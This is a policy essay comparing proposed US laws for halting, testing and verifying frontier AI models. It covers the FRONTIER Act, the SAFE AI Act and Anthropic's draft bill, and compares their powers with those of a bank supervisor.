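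FRONTIER has the most detailed rules on how a halt ends. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. Orders can cover development and internal use as well as release, and breaking one costs up to $10 million a day. But unlike a halt under the invented rule, a final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. If a developer needed twelve months to fix its security, the government would need a 45-day provisional order, a final order and three renewals to keep the model out of use.

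The standard for ordinary reviews in *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is also weaker than it looks. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. "Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier could pass a very dangerous model if it was useful enough. The bill's reporting rules are better because the verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, which would prevent managers from withholding bad findings.

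Anthropic's draft bill would make a model much harder to stop. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators would have to register with the department but wouldn't need a licence. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report an imminent risk.

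In June, Anthropic had proposed testing along the lines of aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Khan contrasts this with OpenAI's proposal from the same month, in which a federal evaluator would test every model before release but couldn't stop the release. A company spokesperson described the October draft as the June proposals in legislative form. I find that hard to accept, because the draft would require the government to win a lawsuit before it could stop a deployment, while an aviation regulator can ground a plane without suing first.

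The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the bills that directly limits scaling. It would let CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". This could cover fast automated research, a danger that FRONTIER's emergency orders would probably miss because it may not look imminent until it is too late to control. However, most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and only the emergency orders would be available almost immediately.

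Unlike earlier drafts, none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). FRONTIER's June predecessor included a three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties in the areas it covered. Khan warned that Congress could override working state laws years before the federal tests existed.

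### How this compares with a bank supervisor

The Federal Reserve's authority over large banks combines several powers that AI regulators have only in part.

| Power | Federal Reserve | European Commission | FRONTIER Act, July version | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the scenario | Writes one every year | Developers write their own, covering four set risks | Developers write their own frameworks, to federal minimum requirements | Government sets the standards and tests models |
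| Getting the data | Banks must supply it | Can demand documents and access to models | Licensed verifiers see unredacted records | Government evaluators work inside companies |
| Fixed consequence | A formula sets the capital requirement | Only the developer's own tiers | None; the Secretary decides | No use or release until the model meets the standards |
| Appeal | 15 days to ask for reconsideration | EU courts | A fast hearing, then federal courts | Sponsors promise due process |

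The developers' own tiers could supply the fixed consequence if someone else decided when a model had reached one. *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, imagines a company called Unicorn AI with 10 to 12 federal examiners working in its offices. Unicorn must notify them 45 days before using a new model internally. A separate federal team then has 30 days to test the version without refusal training, and gets it past a cyber threshold that it had narrowly missed in Unicorn's own tests. Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan. Under its own published framework, it can't use the model until it has fixed the problem.

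I like this design because the regulator doesn't have to invent a threshold for every danger, and the company can't avoid its threshold by running weak tests. But the account is fiction written by the design's supporters, so Unicorn accepts the result with little protest. A real company might spend months arguing that the federal team's methods were unrealistic, so the law would have to keep the halt in place during the dispute, as this one apparently does.

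### Objections to giving a regulator this much power

Bank supervisors have had decades to develop their models, but there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems' progress in improving themselves. Khan argues that a federal test will be binding only to the extent that the agency has the staff to run it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar criticism of that bill.

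This would not take that many people, though. Twelve companies with twelve examiners each would need 144, plus the teams that test the models. Hiring them would be harder, because the developers would pay them far more. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends FRONTIER's private verifiers partly because they can draw on the industry's specialists. But the companies would choose and pay the verifiers. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to be cheap and undemanding. Licences should reduce this problem but not remove it. Khan points out that with roughly five leading developers, the government could do the testing itself, perhaps faster and more independently. That seems right at least for weapons and cyberattacks, where the government has classified knowledge that no private verifier can match.

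Officials could also use the power against companies they dislike. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects the fears of a company that a "capricious executive branch" has already targeted, and these fears are reasonable. A president could delay one developer's model and approve a friendlier rival's. But in June the government stopped Anthropic's models without any law written for the purpose, so rejecting a blocking power won't protect companies from being blocked. A statute can at least require written reasons and give the company a hearing. FRONTIER would do both, put the burden of proof on the Secretary, and require every order to be sent to Congress. It would be the only legal way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could still avoid its requirements by giving a different reason, such as export policy.

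Whether a judge should approve an order beforehand or review it afterwards depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose a court needs 30 days to decide. If the government has to wait, a dangerous model stays in use during that time. If the government can act first, a harmless model is unavailable during that time and the developer loses a month's sales. When the harm can't be undone, the second mistake is less serious, provided the court decides quickly.

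Slower releases can also harm people. A model that finds software flaws can help hospitals repair their systems, and each month of delay leaves those flaws open to attackers. Developers can reduce the delay by submitting a model while still preparing its launch, or by giving it to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A test requirement might also keep out smaller companies. FRONTIER addresses this by requiring verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, though its emergency orders can apply to a frontier developer of any size.

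A deadline for the regulator protects companies from endless delay, but OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model if the evaluators hadn't finished by then. If five companies submitted models in the same month and the agency had three teams, two models could be released untested. Companies could time their submissions to cause this. If testing ran late, the rules could instead allow a limited release, to a small group of vetted customers with close monitoring, until the evaluators finished.
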